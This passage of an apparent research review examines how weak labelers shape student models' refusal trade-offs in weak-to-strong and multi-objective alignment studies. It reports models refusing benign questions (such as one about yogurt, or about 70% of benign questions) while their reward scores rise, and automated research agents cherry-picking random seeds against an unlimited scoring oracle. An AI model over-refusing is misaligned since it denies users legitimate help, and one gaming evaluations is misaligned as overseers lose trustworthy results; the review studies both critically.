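Of the results in these studies, the fairness result comes closest to showing that a student inherits its labeler's threshold. Pawelczyk and colleagues had models predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and counted a model as fair if it predicted high incomes equally often for men and women. A labeler can meet that standard partly by applying different cutoffs to men and women, and a student trained on its labels could learn those cutoffs. The researchers didn't separate cutoffs from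 the ranking of individuals, so the student may have inherited either or both.

The results for privacy were different. The team measured how often an attacker could extract text from a model's training data. Privacy training reduced the labeler's extraction rate from 18% to 14%, but the student's rate barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The labeler's privacy training didn't protect the student's own training data, which the student could still memorize. Applying privacy training directly to the student reduced its rate to 26%.

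These results suggest that a student inherits a property more easily if the labels reflect it. A cautious labeler marks more requests as harmful, so its labels reflect its caution. Caution should therefore transfer more like fairness than like privacy, though Pawelczyk and colleagues didn't test refusals.

For fairness and adversarial robustness, the extra terms lowered task accuracy by no more than 1.5% and improved the properties by up to 3 percentage points. For fairness, an improvement of that size removed about 60% of the measured unfairness.

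But changing the strength of a training term can do more than move a threshold. As the adversarial term became stronger, ordinary task accuracy fell steadily, while robustness rose until the strength reached about 0.4 and then fell as well. A refusal study that changed its labelers' caution by retraining them would therefore need to check that their discrimination stayed the same.

### Rating the answers that students write

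People use assistants to write answers, so ratings of written answers are a more realistic test than choices between two given responses. In *MACPO*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B on answers written by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each round, the three smaller models and Llama 2 70B learned from one another's good answers. Each model also learned to avoid bad answers from a copy of itself trained to behave badly.

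A separate reward model rated the results on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data:

| Student's training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelers' answers | 38.3 | 58.5 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| MACPO, round 2 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 69.8 | 70.3 |

Human judges also preferred MACPO to the method of Burns and colleagues that rewards confident predictions. MACPO won 91% of comparisons on helpfulness and lost 3%. On harmlessness, it won 69% and lost 14%.

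Lyu and colleagues ran separate experiments on the two datasets, so each column of the table describes different students, and the table does not show one student improving on both goals. They also used PKU-SafeRLHF, keeping only examples in which the preferred answer was safe. A student trained on those examples could learn something about both goals, but a reward model gave its answers a single rating, which rose from 51.4 to 63.5.

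Harmlessness ratings can rise because a model refuses more, gives better partial answers or recognizes danger more accurately. Without refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, nobody can tell which happened. The main results also lack a ceiling model, so they don't give a PGR.

The labelers also improved over the rounds, so researchers measuring inheritance would have to specify whether they were comparing the student with the original labelers or the improved ones. The student's ratings kept improving through the third round with three labelers, but began to fall after the second round with only one.

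*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) comes closer to the case that Yang and colleagues left open. In one experiment, a small labeler supplied both helpfulness and harmlessness preferences to a single student. The researchers used OPT models with 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion. The labeler learned from human labels on 30% of Anthropic's preference data and labeled the rest.

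Training on all of the labeler's judgments worked better than training on human labels for harmlessness and for the combined data, but not for helpfulness. Training on only the 30% of pairs the labeler was most confident about worked better than human labels in all three cases. Afzali and colleagues then developed a method that keeps every pair but gives more weight to those the labeler was more confident about.

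The score is the share of prompts on which a reward model rates the trained student's answer above an answer from the same student before preference training. The combined student gets a single score for both goals, so it could have improved on one and worsened on the other. The starting models may also differ, because the team first fine-tuned each one on the preferred responses in its own labeled data. A student that started out worse could win more comparisons without giving better answers than the other students.

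Training only on confident labels could also change how cautious the student is, which a single score would not show. A labeler is probably most confident about blatant cases, so the student may see few borderline requests. It might still learn to rank requests well, but it would have little guidance on where to set its threshold for refusing. Comparing the refusal rates of students trained on all labels and students trained only on confident ones would show whether this happens.

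### Automated researchers and the missing measurement

The largest recent improvement in PGR came from Wen and colleagues, whose AI agents raised it from 0.23 to 0.97 on chat preferences. The labeler was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Both learned from two helpfulness datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included two other benchmarks. The PGR is based on one accuracy score for picking the better response, so it doesn't separate gains in helpfulness from gains in safety.

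One of the agents' methods could be useful for refusals. It had a PGR of 0.78 and works roughly like this:

1. Ask the strong model, before fine-tuning, to compare the two responses using several differently worded prompts.
2. Estimate the labeler's rates of correct detections and false alarms, allowing both to vary from example to example.
3. Combine those rates with the strong model's own judgments to correct the labels.
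4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its predictions to correct the labels again, and repeat.

For refusals, such a method might learn that a labeler often wrongly flags harmless prompts containing words like "kill" and give those labels less weight. But it would need the strong model's own judgments to be good. This method brought no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4, adding 0.5 points on helpfulness preferences. The base model's helpfulness preferences were not strong enough to correct the labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them would help.

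The agents could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times, and Wen and colleagues report that the agents cherry-picked random seeds. Developers using such agents to improve refusals would need to score both types of error and keep a final test set that the agents could not query.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), applied automated research to ten alignment failures. To check whether the fixes preserved other capabilities, it tested only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and it acknowledges that the fixes may have harmed capabilities it didn't measure.

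A narrow search of preprints from June 2025 onward found no weak-to-strong study that reports both over-refusal and harmful compliance, with or without a threshold sweep. Such a study may still exist. Li and colleagues measured both errors in student models, but the teachers weren't weaker than the students. Joad and colleagues measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts at several steering strengths, but their study had no labeler or student model.

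The table compares the seven weak-to-strong studies. None of them tested a range of refusal thresholds. Their gold standards came from sources other than the labeler, but a labeler trained on the same dataset that supplied the test labels may share that dataset's mistakes.

| Study | Labeler and student | Safety or trust measure | Helpfulness or task measure | Gold standard | What the results support |
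|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | Accuracy at sorting safe and unsafe prompts | None | Known type of each prompt | Small gain, which could be a shift or an improvement |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B | Pairwise harmlessness accuracy | None | Dataset labels | A second goal can undo gains beyond the labeler's knowledge |
| Le and colleagues | Llama 1B and 8B, Qwen 1.7B and 8B | Pairwise harmlessness accuracy | Pairwise helpfulness accuracy, in separate students | Dataset labels | Gains over the labeler usually survive a change of dataset |
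| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Mainly Pythia 14M and 410M | Fairness, robustness, privacy | Task accuracy | Dataset labels and extraction attacks | Students partly inherit fairness and robustness, but hardly any privacy |
| Lyu and colleagues | Three 7B to 8B models, Llama 2 70B | Harmlessness ratings | Helpfulness ratings, in separate students | Reward model, GPT-4 and people | Higher ratings on each goal, with no evidence about refusals |
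| Afzali and colleagues | OPT 125M and 1.3B, Qwen 0.5B and 7B | Win rate after harmlessness training | Win rate after helpfulness training, and one rate for both | Reward model | Confident weak labels can beat human labels on this score |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen 0.5B and 4B | None reported separately | Pairwise accuracy on chat preferences | Dataset labels | Nearly the whole gap in overall accuracy can be recovered |

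## What multi-objective alignment studies report

Weak-to-strong studies usually test each student at a single level of caution. Studies of multi-objective alignment, which train a model for several goals at once, often measure a curve of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. But they often score that curve with the same reward models used to train the model, in which case it can't show whether the model got better than its labeler.

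### How a preference weight traces a curve

The usual method needs two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Experimenters combine their scores with a preference weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reward} = w \times \text{harmlessness score} + (1-w) \times \text{helpfulness score}$$

In multi-objective alignment studies, researchers train a language model to earn a high weighted combination of rewards, have it answer a set of test prompts, and plot its average harmlessness score against its average helpfulness score. They repeat this with different weights to get more points, and the best points form the Pareto front.

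Training a separate model for every weight is expensive, so newer methods get many points from fewer training runs:

- Rewarded Soups trains one model for each goal, then averages their parameters in different proportions.
- Rewards-in-Context trains one model with target reward scores in the prompt. Experimenters move along the curve by asking for different scores.
- MAESTRO, introduced by Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, puts the weights themselves in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".
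- Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train a helpful model and an unhelpful one and subtract their parameters. They do the same for harmlessness, then add the two differences to a base model at adjustable strengths.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, avoid weighting the goals because it is hard to say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means in practice. They maximize one goal while requiring a minimum level of the other, and trace the front by changing that minimum.

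In one simple case, a preference weight works exactly like a refusal threshold. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer in full, and always picks the response with the higher combined reward. Let Δh be the harmlessness score it gains by refusing and Δu the helpfulness score it loses. If refusing always loses some helpfulness, the model refuses when

$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta u} > \frac{1-w}{w}$$

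The left side acts as a suspicion score and the right side as the threshold. For example, refusing a question about killing a Python process might gain 1 point of harmlessness and lose 2 points of helpfulness, a ratio of 0.5. Refusing a request for bomb instructions might gain 3 points and lose 1.5, a ratio of 2. The model would refuse the bomb request when the weight on harmlessness is above 1/3, but would refuse the Python question only when it is above 2/3.

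In real weight sweeps, the model can also give a partial answer or add a warning, and each new training run or parameter average can change how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The effect of a given weight also depends on the scale of the scores. If the harmlessness scores doubled, a weight of 1/2 on harmlessness would have the effect that 2/3 had before.

The axes also differ, because a threshold sweep measures each type of error on a separate set of requests, while a reward front usually averages both scores over the same prompts. If most of those prompts are harmful, the helpfulness score falls when the model correctly refuses. Part of the apparent trade-off between safety and helpfulness then exists only because harmful answers count as helpful.

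### When the labeler is also the judge

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to compare MAESTRO with Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and other methods. Their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models were both versions of GPT-2 large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters. Each was trained on the matching half of Bai and colleagues' preference data. The same two models were used to guide training for every method and to score the results.

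In this setup, the small reward models are the weak labeler and Llama is the student. The student is also scored against the labeler's judgments, so it loses points whenever it corrects one of the labeler's mistakes.

A higher front on these axes shows that a method is better at producing responses the labeler rates highly. That is a fair way to compare training methods, but it isn't evidence that the student has a better safety trade-off than its labeler.

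Agnihotri and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training on preference pairs without a reward model, then scoring the results with public reward models. Those reward models may share errors with the training labels if they were trained on similar data. Some of the differences between methods are also small. For phi-1.5, the smallest model, their method scored 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.26 on harmlessness, against 0.28 and 0.24 for the closest competing method, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05.

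### MAESTRO and the held-out reward models

Earlier methods that train one model for all objective weights choose in advance how often each weight appears in training. MAESTRO adjusts these frequencies during training, so that the weights where the model's reward is currently lowest appear more often. Training took 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model at each of 11 weights.

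Lee and colleagues report the hypervolume of each front, averaged over five training runs. The first two columns use prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions, and the last uses summaries of Reddit posts.

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humor and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
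| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |

MAESTRO's lead on harmlessness and helpfulness is much larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.2). On summaries, it ties with Bone Soups. The numbers can be compared only within a column, because the team measured each area from a reference point just below the worst scores of any method in the comparison, so adding a worse method could enlarge every area without changing any model.

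The team then rescored the existing outputs with reward models that weren't used in training. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on harmlessness and helpfulness for both BeaverTails and the data from Bai and colleagues, so its lead doesn't come only from exploiting quirks in its training reward models. Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods that use reinforcement learning. The paper plots the fronts but doesn't report their hypervolumes, so it's unclear how much MAESTRO's lead shrank.

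The rescoring also revealed a serious error in the original harmlessness reward model. On the data from Bai and colleagues, models with a high harmlessness weight refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the held-out one penalized them. Under the new scorers, the cautious half of every method's front got worse on both axes. The students had learned excessive caution from their labeler, which could not be detected from the labeler's own scores.

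Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct, but a test without harmless requests can't measure over-refusal. Refusing is also arguably a mistake in one of their own BeaverTails examples, which asks what animals a person can hunt for fun, since hunting is legal in many places. MAESTRO with equal weights lists deer, turkey and other game and advises checking local laws. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

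### Higher rewards with far more refusals

Liang and colleagues report the clearest case of over-refusal that doesn't show up in a reward plot. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with two versions of their method, one that learns directly from preference pairs and one that uses reinforcement learning. They measured refusals on TruthfulQA, a set of benign factual questions.

| Version | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Benign questions refused |
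|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

The second version scores higher than the first on both reward measures, yet it refuses about seven in ten questions that it should answer. A smaller Llama model's refusals also rose from 16.4% to 70.7% while both its scores improved.

The choice of scorer can also reverse a ranking. Liang and colleagues compared five methods on Llama 3.1 8B. A 7-billion-parameter preference model and GPT-4o both rated Rewarded Soups and Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF as the most harmless, while Perspective API, which detects toxic language, rated the same two as the most harmful. Toxic language is only one kind of harm, so this doesn't prove that the other scorers were wrong. But the two methods also refused 18.9% and 21.2% of the benign questions, compared with 6.5% to 10.1% for the others, so their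 high harmlessness scores probably came at least partly from caution.

### How the trade-off can begin in the labeler

A reward model that favors refusing harmless questions is easy to produce by accident. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on the data from Bai and colleagues. Some learned only from the harmlessness half, some only from the helpfulness half, and some from both. The tests included XSTest prompts, each paired with a refusal and an answer. The reward model's preference between the two gives it an operating point of its own:

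| Training data | Prefers refusal on harmful prompts | Prefers refusal on harmless prompts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 94.2% | 0.64 | −1.90 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 8.6% | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| Both | 86.1% | 36.1% | 1.44 | −0.36 |

The harmlessness models rate almost any refusal above an answer, and the helpfulness models rate almost any answer above a refusal. The GPT-2 large harmlessness model, the same kind that guided training in the MAESTRO comparison, rated refusing above answering for 97% of the harmless prompts. A language model trained with such a labeler could be expected to refuse harmless questions, such as one about yogurt.

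Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two goals interfere with each other, because the mixed models often scored below the specialists. On XSTest, however, most of that deficit comes from a difference in refusal threshold. The harmlessness models beat the mixed ones on harmful prompts only because they prefer refusals nearly everywhere, and the helpfulness models do better on safe prompts only because they nearly always prefer to comply. The mixed models are much better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. A system that chose at random between the two specialists, in proportions set to match the mixed models' 36% over-refusal, would refuse only about 39% of harmful prompts, while the mixed models refuse 86%. The d′ values are rough because they come from averages over several models with very different thresholds, but the comparison with random choice doesn't depend on the shape of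 the ROC curve.

The same issue affects the study's measure of retention, which is the share of test items that a mixed model gets right out of those that at least one specialist gets right. Retention averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests. But low retention doesn't necessarily mean that the mixed model lost a skill. A model that always refuses and another that always answers would together get every refusal test right, though neither can tell any two requests apart. A single model with an imperfect frontier can't match that pair.

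Accuracy on held-out preference pairs gives better evidence for interference. The smallest SmolLM2 model (135 million parameters) was about 6 points less accurate when trained on both goals than its two specialists were on average. The gap was about 4 points at 360 million parameters and 1 point at 1.7 billion. This trend matches what Bai and colleagues found in larger models, though the GPT-2 models showed no steady trend.

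Tanwar and Atanasova also looked at individual neurons, the small units inside a network. About half of the neurons they linked to helpfulness or harmlessness were linked to both, against 30% expected by chance. Switching off these shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons linked to only one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into a mixed model, the activity from the two specialists often shifted its harmlessness judgments in opposite directions, but there was little sign of this on helpfulness tests.

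Many of the neurons linked to harmlessness seem to support a general preference for refusal. Switching them off in the harmlessness models lowered preference for refusal by 27.5 points on XSTest's harmful prompts and 27.1 points on its harmless ones.

In a weak-to-strong study, a student's trade-off may therefore come from its labeler's training data. Even a student that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones could face a steep conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards if the harmlessness labeler rewards refusing both kinds of request. Testing the labeler on gold-labeled requests before training the student would reveal this problem.

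### How much safety training persists

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* uses a ratio that looks much like PGR on two axes. The study trained four open models to use simulated tools, then scored their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Safety means avoiding harmful actions, such as guessing a patient's missing medication dose. Most tasks are legitimate requests that a model shouldn't simply refuse.

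The safety ratio measures how much of the effect of safety training remains after a second round of training on helpfulness:

$$\text{safety persistence} = \frac{\text{safety}_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{\text{safety}_{\text{safety only}} - \text{safety}_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Helpfulness persistence swaps the two goals. The study ran everything at two settings for how far training could move a model from its starting point:

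| Setting | Safety persistence | Helpfulness persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Looser limit | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Tighter limit | 0.84 | 0.04 |

Individual models had safety persistence values between 0.64 and 1.05. The models ended up close to where safety training alone would have put them, whichever goal came first.

The paper measures persistence against a baseline model trained only on the opposite goal. It doesn't use the original model as the baseline because that model's scores reflect its developers' choices. The choice of baseline affects the ratio. Suppose safety is 2.5 after safety training, 2.3 after both rounds, 1.2 after helpfulness training alone and 1.5 in the original model. Persistence is then (2.3 − 1.2)/(2.5 − 1.2), or about 0.85. With the original model as the baseline, it would be (2.3 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5), or 0.80.

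High safety persistence can also mean that the second round of training did very little. If the agents' scores lay exactly on the trade-off line described earlier, a safety persistence of 0.84 would mean that the second round had recovered only 16% of the available helpfulness. The paper acknowledges that its helpfulness training may have been ineffective in general. Safety persistence therefore mostly describes where a model sits on the trade-off line, and it could be high even if the model's frontier had not improved.

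The study handles scoring well. Two models labeled the training data, and each trained agent was judged by the one that had not labeled its data. But neither endpoint of the persistence ratio is a weaker labeler or a model trained on gold labels, so a persistence of 0.84 isn't comparable to a PGR of 0.84.

### Safety gains from automated labels

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on automated safety and helpfulness labels. They call this weak supervision because no person labels the data. But the labeling models were larger than the models they trained, with 8 billion parameters for safety and 13 billion for helpfulness.

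Their method, Self-MOA, works like this:

1. Generate prompts designed to make the current model respond harmfully.
2. Have the model write several responses to each prompt.
3. Score every response for safety and helpfulness with the two labelers.
4. Train the model on pairs of responses, with a weight of 0.99 on safety and 0.01 on helpfulness, then repeat.

Before starting, the team deliberately removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. The table gives the average changes from these unsafe starting models:

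| Test prompts | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 41.2% better | 9.4% lower |
| SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful requests | 35.0% better | 0.3% higher |
| Safe prompts | No average given | 4.1% lower |

The scorers were different from the labelers used in training, which makes the safety gains more credible. But the team tested only one pair of weights, so the results can't separate a shift from an improvement. A model that had only become more cautious would also be safer on attack prompts and less helpful on safe ones. The small loss on safe prompts is less encouraging because Saha and colleagues averaged it over two sets, with 150 prompts in all, that don't resemble harmful requests. The average excludes XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which do resemble such requests.

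The team started from models whose safety training it had removed, which also makes the gains look larger. Some of the gain may come from restoring behavior that the original models had already learned, and the team didn't report how safe those models were.

The main comparison was with the same models trained on about 70,000 human-labeled pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Self-MOA was 17.1% safer on attack prompts and 6.75% less helpful, which again could be a difference in caution. On 30 prompts per model, human raters also gave Self-MOA a 7.9% higher average safety score. That advantage came entirely from Gemma 2. Across the other three models, the average safety scores were 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for training on human labels.

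### Combining curves with a labeler and a ceiling

Unlike weak-to-strong studies, multi-objective alignment studies don't compare their models with the labeler itself or with a ceiling model trained on gold labels. Lee and colleagues compare MAESTRO with models trained separately for each weight, which they treat as an ideal. But those models learn from the same reward models, so their performance shows how well a method can satisfy the labeler, not how well it could do with correct labels.

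Multi-objective studies report trade-off curves, which weak-to-strong studies lack. An experiment combining the two approaches would start by having the reward models score a refusal and a full answer to each request in a gold-labeled set. For each preference weight, the experimenters would count how often the combined score favors the refusal on harmful and on harmless requests. These counts would trace the labeler's own trade-off curve without any further training.

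Researchers would then train the student at the same reward weights, along with a ceiling model whose reward models learned from gold labels. Plotting over-refusal against harmful compliance for the labeler, the student and the ceiling model would show whether the student had copied, shifted or improved the labeler's trade-off.
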